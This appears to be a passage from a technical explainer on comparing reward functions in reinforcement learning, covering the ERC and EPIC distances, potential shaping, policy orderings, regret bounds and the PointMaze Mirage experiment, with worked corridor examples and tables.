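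A ranking can sometimes determine relative sizes too, if it includes short clips as well as whole episodes. In one example from the same work, a task has a single state and two actions with rewards 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice earns 1 + γ, the same as taking the second action once. A ranking that includes this tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards. For rankings of whole episodes, Skalse and colleagues could describe only some of the reward functions that share a ranking, and leave the full description as an open problem.

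### Which reward functions have distance zero

The two reward functions in the corridor example had different tables but a distance of 0. Skalse and colleagues describe all such pairs for discounted tasks with finitely many states and actions. They treat every episode as endless, with a reward of 0 at each step after the task ends.

A transition is reachable if it occurs in some possible episode. Potential shaping is k-initial if its potential Φ has the same value k in every possible start state, and Φ must be 0 in states where the task has ended. The returns of R_B are a positive affine function of those of R_A on every possible episode exactly when, for some λ > 0 and some k-initial Φ,

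R_B(s, a, s′) = λR_A(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on every reachable transition. On unreachable transitions R_B can take any values at all.

Several theorems describe how much different kinds of information reveal about a reward function. The returns of all possible episodes determine it up to shaping with k = 0 and changes on unreachable transitions. The noisy comparisons described above also leave k undetermined, because they reveal only differences between returns. Preferences between all lotteries over episodes leave both k and the scale undetermined. ERC removes the mean and scale of the returns before comparing them, so neither k nor the scale affects it. As long as the returns vary and the coverage distribution includes every possible episode, the reward functions at distance 0 from R_A are exactly those that give the same preferences between lotteries as R_A.

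One half of the proof follows from how each change affects the return. Shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the return of an endless episode, and with k-initial shaping this is −k for every start state. Scaling multiplies every return by λ, and rewards on unreachable transitions do not affect any return.

The other half has to recover a potential from the returns alone. Suppose g(τ; R_B) = λg(τ; R_A) + c on every possible episode, and let k = −c. The steps are:

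1. Pick a reachable state s and any possible continuation ξ from it. Define Φ(s) as the difference λg(ξ; R_A) − g(ξ; R_B).
2. Show that Φ(s) doesn't depend on the choice of ξ. Take an opening ζ of n steps that leads from a start state to s. The return of the whole episode is g(ζ) + γⁿg(ξ), and by assumption the difference for the whole episode is k. Hence γⁿΦ(s) = k − [λg(ζ; R_A) − g(ζ; R_B)]. The right-hand side doesn't contain ξ, so every continuation gives the same value.
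3. Take a reachable transition from s to s′, followed by a continuation ξ′. Under either reward function, the return from s is the reward for the transition plus γ times the return from s′. Subtracting one from the other gives Φ(s) = λR_A(s, a, s′) − R_B(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′), which rearranges to the formula for R_B above.
4. If s is a start state, the opening can be empty, so Φ(s) = k.

For the corridor with a charge per move, λ is 9. From cell 1, going straight to the goal returns 1 under R_A and −1 under R_B, so Φ = 9 × 1 + 1 = 10. From cell 2, the returns are 0.9 and −1.9, so Φ = 8.1 + 1.9 = 10. Cell 3 also gives 10, and the goal gives 0. A move from cell 2 to cell 1 therefore has reward 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and the move into the goal has reward 9 + 0 − 10 = −1, both of which match the charge per move.

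Changing the reward on unreachable transitions is harmless only while they stay unreachable. Suppose a learned reward agrees with R_A except that it gives 100 when the robot tries to go right from cell 2 and stays where it is. This never happens on a dry floor, so the distance is 0 no matter how many episodes we collect there. On a wet floor, the best policy for the learned reward goes back and forth between cells 1 and 2, which gives the wheels more chances to spin.

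The condition on the start states also makes this class smaller than the one Gleave and colleagues count as equivalent, which allows any bounded potential. For example, the potential used earlier as a hint for the robot, the negative of its distance to the goal, is −3 in one start cell and −2 in the other, so it isn't k-initial.

### Same optimal policies, different returns

Two reward functions can have the same optimal policies even if no positive affine change turns one's returns into the other's. Suppose an agent chooses once between three actions, with returns (1, 0, 0) under R_A and (1, 0.9, 0) under R_B. The first action is the only optimal one under both. But no affine change relates the returns, because the second and third actions have the same return under R_A and different returns under R_B. If the sample contains all three actions equally often, the correlation is about 0.58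 and the distance about 0.46.

Rewards with the same optimal action can have a negative correlation. Gleave and colleagues give an example of a wrong reward that passes the usual check. Suppose the outcomes A, B and C in that example have returns of 1, 0.9 and 0 under the user's reward, and 1, 0 and 0.9 under the model's. A is the best outcome under both, but if the outcomes are sampled equally, ρ is about −0.34 and the distance is 0.82, which is greater than the distance between uncorrelated returns.

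Skalse and colleagues work out exactly how far two reward functions can differ while sharing all their optimal policies. R_B has the same optimal policies as R_A if and only if one can assign each state s a number Ψ(s) such that

E[R_B(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under R_A. The expectation is over the next state s′.

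One can build such a reward function by choosing any Ψ, setting the rewards of the optimal actions so that they attain Ψ(s) exactly, and letting every other action fall short by any amount. In the three-action example, Ψ is 1 at the start and 0 afterwards, so the second action can return any value below 1, such as 0.9, 0 or −1,000.

The proof uses the Bellman optimality equation, in which the best expected return from a state equals the maximum over actions of the expected value of the reward plus γ times the best expected return from the next state. Only one assignment of numbers to states satisfies this equation. Since every state has at least one optimal action, the condition above makes Ψ satisfy the equation for R_B. Hence Ψ(s) is the best expected return from s under R_B, and the actions that attain it are the optimal ones. Conversely, if the optimal actions agree, we can take Ψ to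 be the best expected return under R_B.

Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can reach the highest J and still choose badly in states it never visits. The theorem uses a slightly stricter notion of optimality that requires good choices in those states too. When the returns of two reward functions are related by a positive affine change, the same actions are optimal in every reachable state, because k-initial shaping lowers the expected return of all actions in a state by the same Φ(s).

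The corridor shows how much larger this class is than the set at distance 0. If going left in cell 3 leaves the robot where it is, the dry corridor has six reachable transitions outside the goal, two from each of the other cells. Three numbers determine a reward function at distance 0 from R_A: λ, the potential k that cells 2 and 3 share, and the potential of cell 1. A reward function with the same optimal policies can have any rewards for the three moves to the right and any sufficiently low rewards for the three moves to the left, so all six rewards can vary. Almost any small change to R_A keeps "always right" optimal, but only changes that amount to adjusting λ and the two potentials keep the distance at exactly 0.

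Two reward functions have the same set of optimal policies if their returns are related by a positive affine transformation across all possible episodes, but they can also have the same set without this relation. A distance of 0 with full coverage therefore establishes that the optimal policies agree, though they may also agree when the distance is positive.

### The best policies or the whole ordering

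Whether the distance of 0.46 in the three-action example is a false alarm depends on what the comparison is for. Skalse and colleagues note that we often don't need to identify the true reward function uniquely, because all the candidates may lead to the same outcome. If someone computes an optimal policy and runs it in the same environment, the two reward functions are interchangeable, and it doesn't matter how they rank policies that nobody will use.

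But training often stops short of an optimal policy, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the entire policy ordering. If training in the three-action example settles on the second action, the loss is only 0.1 under R_B but 1 under R_A. Another reason to preserve the ordering is that, among the outcomes A, B and C, the order of B and C matters once A is unattainable.

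A small change in returns can also change the set of optimal policies. Returns of (1, 0.99, 0) and (1, 1.01, 0) have different optimal actions, but choosing the wrong one reduces the return by only 0.01. A distance based only on the optimal-policy set would treat this pair as different and the pair (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.9, 0) as identical. Most users presumably care more about the size of the loss than about whether the two sets match exactly.

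Skalse and Abate base their requirements on the loss from using the wrong reward. Suppose R_A is the true reward and someone replaces policy π₁ with a policy π₂ that R_B ranks at least as high. The loss is J_A(π₁) − J_A(π₂), and the relative loss is this difference divided by the gap in J_A between the best and worst policies. They call a distance sound if the relative loss is never more than some fixed multiple of the distance, and complete if the largest relative loss is always at least some other fixed positive multiple of it. If a distance is both sound and complete, the worst-case relative loss is small exactly when the distance is small.

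For (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.9, 0), this loss is large. Let π₁ take the first action 90% of the time and the third action otherwise, and let π₂ always take the second action. Both policies have an expected return of 0.9 under R_B, so switching from π₁ to π₂ loses nothing under R_B. Under R_A, the switch lowers the expected return from 0.9 to 0, a loss of 90% of the full range, even though the first action is best under both reward functions.

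Skalse and Abate prove that a sound and complete distance must be 0 exactly when the two reward functions have the same policy ordering. If the distance is 0, then by soundness, moving to a policy that is at least as good under R_B never causes a loss under R_A, and vice versa by symmetry, so the orderings agree. If the orderings agree, no such move can cause a loss, so the distance is 0 by completeness. The argument is convincing when training may be imperfect. It is weaker where training reliably finds the optimum, because a good algorithm would discard both π₁ and π₂ in the example.

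ERC is stricter still, because it requires agreement on every lottery over episodes, including those no policy can produce. In the gamble, the agent can choose how often to gamble but can't change the odds of the coin. With a jackpot of 1.2 instead of 1.9, gambling less is still better than gambling more, so every policy keeps its rank, but ρ is 0.92. Skalse and Abate prove that, if every state is reachable, two reward functions order policies the same way exactly when they differ by some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping with any potential, and S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Positive scaling doesn't affect the ERC distance, but either of the other two can make it positive.

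## When the distance changes though optimal policies do not

Potential shaping doesn't change the optimal policies of an endless discounted task, but it can raise the ERC distance to its maximum of 1. On the dry floor of the corridor, a robot that always goes right gets a return of 0.9 from cell 2 and 0.81 from cell 3. The earlier hint, where Φ is minus the distance to the goal, adds 2 to every return from cell 2 and 3 to every return from cell 3, making them 2.9 and 3.81. This reverses their order, so ρ is −1 and the distance is 1, although "always right" is optimal under both reward functions.

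Adding random rewards that average to zero can also change the distance without changing which policies are optimal. Adding a constant to the reward at every step, however, can turn the best policy into the worst if the agent's behavior affects the length of the episode. In that case, a large distance is correct.

### The two terms that shaping leaves behind

Let R′ be the shaped version of R. Over an episode of T steps, the potentials of all the intermediate states cancel, which leaves

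g(τ; R′) = g(τ; R) + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Adding a constant to the returns doesn't change their Pearson correlation, so shaping affects the distance only if these two extra terms vary between episodes. Gleave and colleagues give two cases where they don't. In the first, every episode has the same start state and the same end state. In the second, the task is endless and discounted, so the end term goes to zero and only the start state has to be fixed.

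If γ is below 1, the condition on start and end states is not enough, because the end term depends on T as well as on s_T. With γ = 0.9 and an end state of potential 5, the end term is 3.65 after three steps and 2.95 after five. The episodes must therefore also have the same length, unless the end state has potential 0.

### Finishing the task and running out of time

An episode can stop because the task is over or because a time limit has run out. *Gymnasium* (2024), the paper on a common software interface for reinforcement learning environments, calls these termination and truncation. Termination depends on the state the agent has reached, and is usually modeled as a final state that the agent never leaves and in which every later reward is 0. In truncation, the experimenter stops recording although the agent could have gone on collecting rewards.

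How to interpret the end term depends on this distinction. Suppose an agent makes one move, to exit X for a reward of 1 or to exit Y for a reward of 0, and the task then ends. We shape this reward with γ = 0.9, a potential of 0 at X and a potential of 5 at Y. Ignoring the −Φ(s₀) term, which is the same for both choices, X is still worth 1 but Y is now worth 4.5. The shaping has changed the optimal action, so the distance of 1 between the two rewards is appropriate.

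This doesn't contradict the theorem of Ng and colleagues. If the agent stayed at Y forever and the shaping continued, each further step would add a reward of 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. Discounted, these rewards sum to −4.5, which cancels the bonus. If a program stops counting at the exit, its total leaves them out. The standard remedy is to require Φ = 0 in every terminal state, which *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) credits to Grzes. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when a neural network learns the potential, training doesn't guarantee this condition, so the designer has to impose it separately.

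When a time limit cuts off an endless task, the truncated returns contain an end term, γᵀΦ(s_T), where s_T is the state the agent was in at the cutoff. This term appears only because the recording stopped, and the optimal policies of the endless task haven't changed. With γ = 0.99, the end term takes about 460 steps to shrink to 1% of the last potential, Φ(s_T). With γ = 0.9, it takes 44 steps.

Someone who knows the potential can set it to 0 at the last step. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) does this for exploration bonuses, and the method also works when episodes end at different times. But someone comparing a learned reward with the true one usually can't separate the potential from the rest of the learned reward, and in that case the simplest remedy is to use longer episodes.

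### Two start states

To see how far the start term alone can move the distance, suppose that the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability, and that Φ is c in one and −c in the other. Let Φ be 0 wherever the task ends, so that the end term disappears. Let the unshaped return have variance v and be unrelated to the start state. Shaping then subtracts either c or −c from the return with equal probability, and the subtracted amount has mean 0 and variance c².

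Start with two identical reward functions and shape one of them. The covariance between the returns (the average product of their deviations from the mean) is still v, since the start term is unrelated to the unshaped return. The shaped return has variance v + c², so

ρ = v / √(v(v + c²)) = 1 / √(1 + c²/v).

Now shape both copies, using Φ for one and −Φ for the other. Both returns have variance v + c², but the start terms have opposite signs and contribute −c² to the covariance:

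ρ = (v − c²) / (v + c²).

Finally, take two reward functions whose returns are uncorrelated and shape both with the same Φ. The only thing their returns have in common is the start term, so

ρ = c² / (v + c²).

With v = 1 and c = 3, the results are:

| Comparison | ρ before shaping | ρ after shaping | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical rewards, one shaped | 1 | 0.316 | 0 | 0.58 |
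| Identical rewards, shaped in opposite directions | 1 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Uncorrelated rewards, shaped alike | 0 | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.22 |

The last row is the most worrying because the two uncorrelated rewards can have different optimal policies. Suppose that from either start state the agent picks one of four actions, which return 1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0 under R_A and 0, 1.41, 0 and −1.41 under R_B. If all four actions are equally common in the sample, both returns have variance 1 and they are uncorrelated. The best action under R_A is average under R_B, and vice versa. After shaping, the distance between the two rewards is 0.22, well below the 0.58 between a reward function and its own shaped copy.

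In the corridor, the return depends on the start state, so shaping only one of the rewards was enough to bring the correlation to −1. Before shaping, the robot's return is 0.09 higher from cell 2, but the hint adds 1 more from cell 3, which outweighs that difference.

### Correcting the published argument

Gleave and colleagues argue that when the start state is random, shaping can change the ERC distance between any two reward functions to arbitrary values. The claim is right, but the potentials they use don't prove it.

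They assume at least two possible start states, s_A and s_B, and choose a potential that is c in both and 0 everywhere else. They shape both reward functions with it and conclude that the correlation tends to 1 as c grows. If s_A and s_B are the only start states, shaping subtracts c from every return and the correlation doesn't change. The argument needs a third start state, where the potential is 0. If p is the probability of starting in s_A or s_B, the potential of the start state has variance c²p(1 − p), which is 0 when p = 1.

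For the opposite extreme, they set the potential to c in s_A and −c in s_B, and conclude that the distance tends to 1 as c grows. But if both reward functions get this potential, both returns fall by c for episodes starting in s_A and rise by c for episodes starting in s_B. As c grows, this shared change dominates both returns, so their correlation tends to 1 and the distance to 0.

When c is large, shaping both reward functions with the same ±c potential Φ brings the distance close to 0, as in the last row of the table. Shaping one with Φ and the other with −Φ brings it close to 1. If R_A is shaped with a large c and R_B with b in place of c, the correlation moves continuously from nearly −1 to nearly 1 as b rises from −c to c, so the distance takes every value between those two extremes.

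### PointMass, HalfCheetah and Hopper

How much this matters in practice depends on how differently the rewards are shaped. Gleave and colleagues tested hand-designed reward functions in several simulated tasks, using random actions.

In PointMass, the sparse reward is 1 whenever the agent is within 0.05 of the middle of the line, and the dense reward is a shaped version of it. Each comes with and without a penalty for strong acceleration. ERC gave a misleading distance of 0.56 between a sparse reward and its dense equivalent, while EPIC gave less than 0.001.

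A distance of 0.56 means a correlation of about 0.37. If the shaping terms were unrelated to the sparse return, their variance would have to be about six times that of the sparse return to lower the correlation this much. That seems quite possible for a sparse reward. An agent acting at random may rarely pass through the middle, so the sparse returns would vary little, while its position changes in every episode.

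The dense reward is printed as Sparse(x) + |x′| − |x|, but exact shaping with γ = 0.99 would need 0.99|x′| − |x|, so the printed formula adds an extra 0.01|x′| at every step. The near-zero EPIC distance suggests that the code included the discount. The printed shaping term also rewards the agent for moving away from the middle. This would make it a poor guide for training, but reversing the sign of a potential doesn't change which policies are optimal.

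HalfCheetah is a simulated running robot whose reward functions favor moving forward or backward, with or without a penalty on the controls. ERC gave reasonable distances here and in Hopper, which Gleave and colleagues attribute to the rewards all being similarly shaped. This is weak evidence that ERC is reliable when shaping differs. Two copies of a reward with the same shaping have distance 0, so these tasks were very unlikely to produce the false alarm that appeared in PointMass.

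One result in the Hopper environment did favour ERC. EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71 between running and backflipping rewards regardless of which direction each rewarded, but ERC gave lower distances when both rewarded the same direction.

A likely reason is that ERC adds up reward over whole episodes. A random episode that happens to move the robot forward might score well on both forward rewards, even if the two are barely related on any single step. Gleave and colleagues say that ERC may be attractive in some circumstances, especially because it is easy to implement, but they warn against using it alone because shaping is likely to make the results misleading.

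### Centring returns by start state

To remove the start term, one can group the episodes by start state, subtract each group's mean return from the returns in that group, and correlate the centred returns of all the groups together. Shaping changes every return from s₀ by −Φ(s₀), so it changes the group's mean by the same amount and the subtraction cancels it.

Here are four episodes from the dry corridor, two from each start cell, with the same hint as before:

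| Episode | Return | Shaped return | Centred return | Centred shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2, straight to the goal | 0.900 | 2.900 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Cell 2, one step back | 0.729 | 2.729 | −0.086 | −0.086 |
| Cell 3, straight to the goal | 0.810 | 3.810 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| Cell 3, one step back | 0.656 | 3.656 | −0.077 | −0.077 |

Centring reduces the ERC distance between the original and shaped rewards from 0.80 to 0. In the example with potentials of 3 and −3, it restores the three correlations to 1, 1 and 0.

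Centring discards the differences in average return between start states, but this loses nothing that matters for choosing a policy, because the policy has no influence on where it starts. If the centred distance is 0 and the sample covers every possible episode, then

g(τ; R_B) = λg(τ; R_A) + h(s₀)

for some λ > 0 and some function h of the start state. Averaging over the episodes of a policy gives J_B = λJ_A + E[h(s₀)], where the last term is the same for all policies. The policy ordering is therefore the same under both rewards.

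The earlier proof that recovers a potential from the returns still works, except that Φ can now differ between start states. Centring therefore extends the class at distance 0 from k-initial shaping to shaping with any potential that is 0 where the task ends.

In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) give a corresponding condition for rankings. They define preferences between individual trajectories only when the trajectories share a start state. For endless tasks, they prove that potential shaping preserves the ranking of trajectory distributions by expected return if and only if those distributions all have the same start-state distribution.

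Each start state needs at least two episodes, because with only one, the mean return equals that episode's return and the centred return is 0. Two are enough in principle, because estimating the mean from so few episodes shrinks the covariance and both variances by the same factor, which cancels in the correlation.

Continuous state spaces are harder to handle because no two episodes begin in exactly the same state. With a simulator, one can reset to each start state and run the policy several times. If only stored data is available, one can instead fit a model that predicts the return from the start state and subtract its predictions, although any error in the fit leaves some of the effect of shaping in the returns.

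Some training algorithms use the same cancellation when they subtract a reference value, called a baseline, from each return to reduce noise. In *PhysEDA* (2026), a method for chip design, every episode begins with an empty layout, so Φ(s₀) is a constant that the baseline removes. But episodes can end in different layouts, and the remaining shaping term depends on the final layout. That term is guaranteed to be harmless only if all final layouts have the same potential.

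Centring by end state as well would remove that term from truncated episodes of equal length, but it would also subtract real differences between good and bad policies, because the agent's choices affect where it ends up. In PointMass, episodes stopped after 50 steps, so centring by start state could have removed only part of the problem.

### Chance rewards that average out

Rewards can also differ in the values they assign to chance outcomes. Suppose that after the agent has acted, a fair coin flip determines whether it ends in a red or a blue state. R_B is the same as R_A, except that it is 3 higher in the red state and 3 lower in the blue one. No policy can influence the coin, so each policy's expected return is the same under both rewards.

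This is an instance of S′-redistribution, which Skalse and colleagues prove leaves the Q-function unchanged. The Q-function gives the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and then following the policy. Any policy that an algorithm derives from the Q-function therefore stays the same too.

Individual returns do change, though. Let R_A's return have variance v, and let the chance reward have variance n and be unrelated to it. The covariance of the two returns is v and the variance under R_B is v + n, so

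ρ = v / √(v(v + n)) = √(v / (v + n)).

For the coin, n is 9. If v is 1, ρ is 0.316 and the distance is 0.58, the same as after shaping one of two identical rewards with c = 3. Centring by start state doesn't help, because the coin lands after the episode begins.

If the luck also affects R_A's return, the result can be worse. Put the robot in cell 1 on the wet floor, where its wheels spin one time in ten when it tries to go right. R_A pays 1 for reaching the goal. R_B pays the same, but adds 0.9 whenever the wheels spin and subtracts 0.1 whenever a move to the right succeeds. The average adjustment is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0. With γ = 0.9, "always right" produces these returns:

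| Spins before reaching the goal | Return under R_A | Return under R_B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 2.439 |

In every such episode, the return under R_B is 9 minus 8.1 times the return under R_A. The correlation is therefore exactly −1 and the distance is 1, although no policy's average return changes.

Correlating expected returns instead of individual ones avoids this problem. Each policy in a chosen set runs many times from the same distribution of start states, and its average returns under the two reward functions give one point in the correlation. The chance rewards average out. In an endless task, shaping also stops affecting the correlation, because −Φ(s₀) has the same mean for every policy.

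The price is a much larger number of episodes. Suppose that the expected returns of the chosen policies have variance 1 and that the chance reward has variance 9, as with the coin. Averaging N episodes reduces the chance part to 9/N. Leaving out other sources of randomness, the correlation is then 1/√(1 + 9/N):

| Episodes per policy | ρ | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.316 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.725 | 0.37 |
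| 100 | 0.958 | 0.15 |
| 900 | 0.995 | 0.05 |

The true distance is 0, and it takes about 900 episodes per policy to bring the estimate down to 0.05. With 50 policies, that makes 45,000 episodes for 50 data points, one per policy. ERC would get 45,000 data points from the same episodes, but its distance would be 0.58 no matter how many points it used.

The choice of policies matters as well. If they all behave much alike, their expected returns hardly differ and the leftover noise dominates. If none of them exploits a flaw in the learned reward, the flaw may not show up in the averages. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of Muslimani and colleagues also compares expected returns, but it uses only their order. It counts how many pairs of trajectory distributions a person and a reward function rank the same way and how many they rank oppositely, with a correction for ties. Its result likewise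 depends on which distributions one includes.

Expected returns also depend on the transition rule, so two rewards that agree on average under one rule may disagree badly under another. More data can't reduce this problem. Skalse and colleagues prove an extreme version of it. For any two transition rules, we can assign any number to each action in each state where the rules differ. Any reward function then has an S′-redistribution under the first rule whose average rewards under the second rule are those numbers.

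As a small example, suppose the wet floor gets wetter, so the wheels spin on half of the attempts to go right, while moves to the left always work. Each attempt to go right then earns an average adjustment of 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4 under R_B. From cell 1, heading for the goal is worth about 1.6, while repeatedly stepping back to cell 2 and trying to go right until it works is worth about 2.5. So the best policy under R_B never reaches the goal, whereas under R_A the robot should still go straight there.

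Averaging over policies on the original floor would have given these two rewards a distance of 0, which is correct if the robot stays on that floor. If a learned reward will be used elsewhere, the chance rewards that ERC detects may be a useful warning.

### A constant on every step

Adding a constant b to every reward in an endless discounted task doesn't change the correlation, because it adds b/(1 − γ) to every return. If the task can end, the total added depends on how long the episode lasts, so the correlation can change.

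Suppose a task gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent finishes, without discounting. Episodes of 5, 10 and 20 steps have returns of −5, −10 and −20, so the shortest is the best. Adding 2 to each step's reward changes the returns to 5, 10 and 20, so the shortest episode is now the worst and ρ is −1. The distance of 1 is correct because the agent should now delay finishing as long as it can, like the corridor robot that receives 1 per move.

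Adding a constant b to every reward is potential shaping in the endless task but not here, because terminal states must have potential 0 and the constant potential that produces this change is b/(γ − 1) in every state. Without discounting, no constant potential produces it. If the agent kept receiving the constant after finishing, finishing early would no longer reduce how much of it the agent collects, and the constant would again make no difference.

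In the dry corridor, one can work out exactly how large the constant may be. Keep the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, with γ = 0.9, and add b to every move up to and including the one into the goal. If g is the original return, the new return is

(1 − 9b)g + 10b.

Here the distance jumps from 0 to 1 as b passes 1/9, which is also where the optimal policy changes. If b is below 1/9, the slope is positive, the distance is 0 and the robot should still go straight to the goal. If b is above 1/9, the slope is negative, the distance is 1 and the robot should never reach the goal. At exactly 1/9, every episode returns 10/9, so all policies are equally good and the distance is undefined.

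Language models that write reward functions can introduce per-step bonuses of this kind. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that generated rewards need not take the form of potential shaping, so the optimal policy is not guaranteed to stay the same. A repeated bonus can favour longer episodes or delay the end of the task. Giving the bonus only once, for reaching a milestone, prevents it from accumulating but can still change how the reward function ranks trajectories.

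The length of an episode is informative only if the agent can influence it. When every episode lasts the same number of steps, as in PointMass, adding a constant to the reward changes every return by the same amount, so the distance stays the same. But if recordings of an endless task stop at different times for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a simulator crash, adding a constant can change the distance even though the task is the same. Two otherwise unrelated rewards that both average about 1 per step will also look alike, because both totals grow with the length of the recording. Cutting all the recordings at the same step avoids both problems, but episodes in which the agent finished the task should keep their own length.

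## When the distance misses a difference in optimal behaviour

Two reward functions can be very close in ERC distance and still have optimal policies that behave quite differently. The correlation weights each episode by how often it appears in the sample, but an agent that maximises return seeks the best episode, however rare.

### A rare episode

Suppose an agent can choose freely among many episodes. Under the true reward function R_A, one rare episode, sampled with probability p, returns 0. Half of the other sampled episodes return 1 and half return −1. A second reward function, R_B, gives the rare episode a return of h and every other episode the same return as R_A.

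The mean return under R_A is 0 and the variance is 1 − p. Under R_B, the mean is hp and the variance works out at (1 − p)(1 + h²p). The rare episode's return under R_A equals the mean, so it adds nothing to the covariance, which is also 1 − p. Therefore

ρ = (1 − p) / √((1 − p) · (1 − p)(1 + h²p)) = 1/√(1 + h²p).

With h = 2, the rare episode has the highest return under R_B, so an agent that optimises R_B picks it every time. Its true return is then 0 when it could have been 1. True returns only run from −1 to 1, so the agent loses half the range. The loss is the same for every p, but the distance isn't:

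| Probability of the rare episode | Correlation | ERC distance | Chance that 1,000 episodes miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.845 | 0.28 | about 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.981 | 0.10 | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.03 | 37% |
| 0.0001 | 0.9998 | 0.01 | 90% |

If the sample misses the rare episode, the estimated distance is 0 no matter how large h is. The exact distance would reveal a very large error, since it is 0.67 when p = 0.0001 and h = 1,000. The hardest errors to detect are those just large enough to change the optimal policy. Here h only has to exceed 1 to do that, and with h = 1.01 the exact distance is 0.005.

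The loss can also be larger. If the rare episode has a true return of −1 and R_B adds 2.1 to it, an agent that optimises R_B gets the lowest true return instead of the highest, while the distance for p = 0.0001 is still about 0.01.

### A bound on regret

A small distance does limit the regret if the sample covers the optimal policies well enough. Gleave and colleagues prove such a bound for EPIC, and the bound derived here is for ERC.

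Let π_A and π_B be optimal policies for R_A and R_B. Suppose neither policy makes any episode more than K times as likely as the coverage distribution 𝒟 does, and let σ_A be the standard deviation of the returns under R_A over 𝒟. Then

J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_B) ≤ 4σ_A√K · D_ERC(R_A, R_B).

Write E_𝒟, E_A and E_B for averages over the episodes of 𝒟, π_A and π_B. The proof has four steps:

1. Standardise both returns using their means and standard deviations over 𝒟, and let Δ = Z_A − Z_B. The proof of the triangle inequality showed that E_𝒟[Δ²] = 4D², where D is the ERC distance.
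2. Divide the regret by σ_A, which gives E_A[Z_A] − E_B[Z_A]. Adding and subtracting the averages of Z_B turns this into E_A[Δ] − E_B[Δ] + (E_A[Z_B] − E_B[Z_B]).
3. Drop the bracket. It can't be positive, because no policy has a higher expected return under R_B than π_B.
4. Bound the other two terms. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so E_A[Δ]² ≤ E_A[Δ²] ≤ K · E_𝒟[Δ²] = 4KD². Each term is therefore at most 2√K · D in size, and together they are at most 4√K · D.

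The bound can be informative for a single choice between a few actions. The earlier pair of reward functions has returns (1, 0.99, 0) and (1, 1.01, 0). If the three actions are sampled equally often, K is 3, σ_A is 0.47 and the distance is 0.0087, so the regret is at most 0.028, compared with an actual regret of 0.01.

In the rare-episode example with h = 2 and p = 0.0001, the rare episode is 10,000 times as likely under π_B as in the sample. Then √K is 100 and the bound is 4, which is uninformative because returns differ by at most 2.

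### Why K grows with the length of an episode

Suppose an agent chooses among four actions at each of 20 steps in a deterministic environment, and the optimal policy for R_B follows one particular sequence of actions. A policy that chooses actions uniformly at random produces this sequence with probability 4⁻²⁰, so K is 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, and √K is about a million. Each extra step doubles √K.

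The distance would have to be below 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ to guarantee a regret of at most 0.1σ_A. The correlation would then differ from 1 by about 10⁻¹⁵, which is close to the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic.

A tighter proof could not remove the factor √K from the bound. If the rare episode is that one sequence of 20 actions and h = 2, the distance is about one in a million, but the agent still loses half the range. The bound is 4 and the loss is 1, as before, so the bound would fail without √K. A sample of 131,072 random episodes, the number Gleave and colleagues used, would have roughly a one in eight million chance of containing the sequence.

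K can be much smaller in practice, because Δ depends only on an episode's two returns. If the first action alone determines both returns, the 20-step task is no harder than a single choice between four actions, and K = 4 is enough.

Changing the sample can also lower K. If a tenth of the episodes come from π_A and a tenth from π_B, no episode is more than ten times as likely under either policy as under the sample, so the regret is at most about 12.6σ_A times the distance. But this requires training both policies, which ERC was supposed to avoid. Anyone who has π_B and can query R_A might as well measure the policy's true return directly. Adding episodes from partly trained policies instead requires less training but gives no guarantee.

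In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove a related result about the average error of a learned reward on its data distribution, rather than a correlation. For a given distribution, a low enough error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which a learned reward can reach that level and still lead to a policy with high regret. The rare-episode example has the same structure, since for any positive threshold on the distance, a small enough p brings the distance below it.

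### Mirage and the choice of sample

Gleave and colleagues tested how much the choice of sample matters in PointMaze. They compared the true reward with five others, four of which they learned from synthetic data generated with the true reward:

- Regression fits the true reward's values directly.
- Preferences learns from comparisons between pairs of trajectories.
- Two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) learn from an expert's demonstrations. AIRL trains a reward model to tell the expert's behaviour from that of a second policy, the generator, which is learning to imitate the expert at the same time. One version's reward depends only on the state, and the other's depends on the action too.

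The fifth is Mirage, which gives a larger reward near its one misleading spot, the "mirage", than the true reward function gives at the goal. The spot is far from the agent's starting point and on the other side of the wall.

They measured each reward's distance from the true one on episodes from the random, expert and mixed policies. They also trained new policies on each reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, and measured these policies' true returns. Returns closer to zero are better.

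| Reward function | ERC, random | ERC, expert | ERC, mixed | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.010 | 0.091 | 0.002 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.025 | 0.360 | 0.020 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.549 | 0.523 | 0.240 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.803 | 0.722 | 0.964 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
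| Mirage | 0.035 | below 0.00001 | 0.166 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

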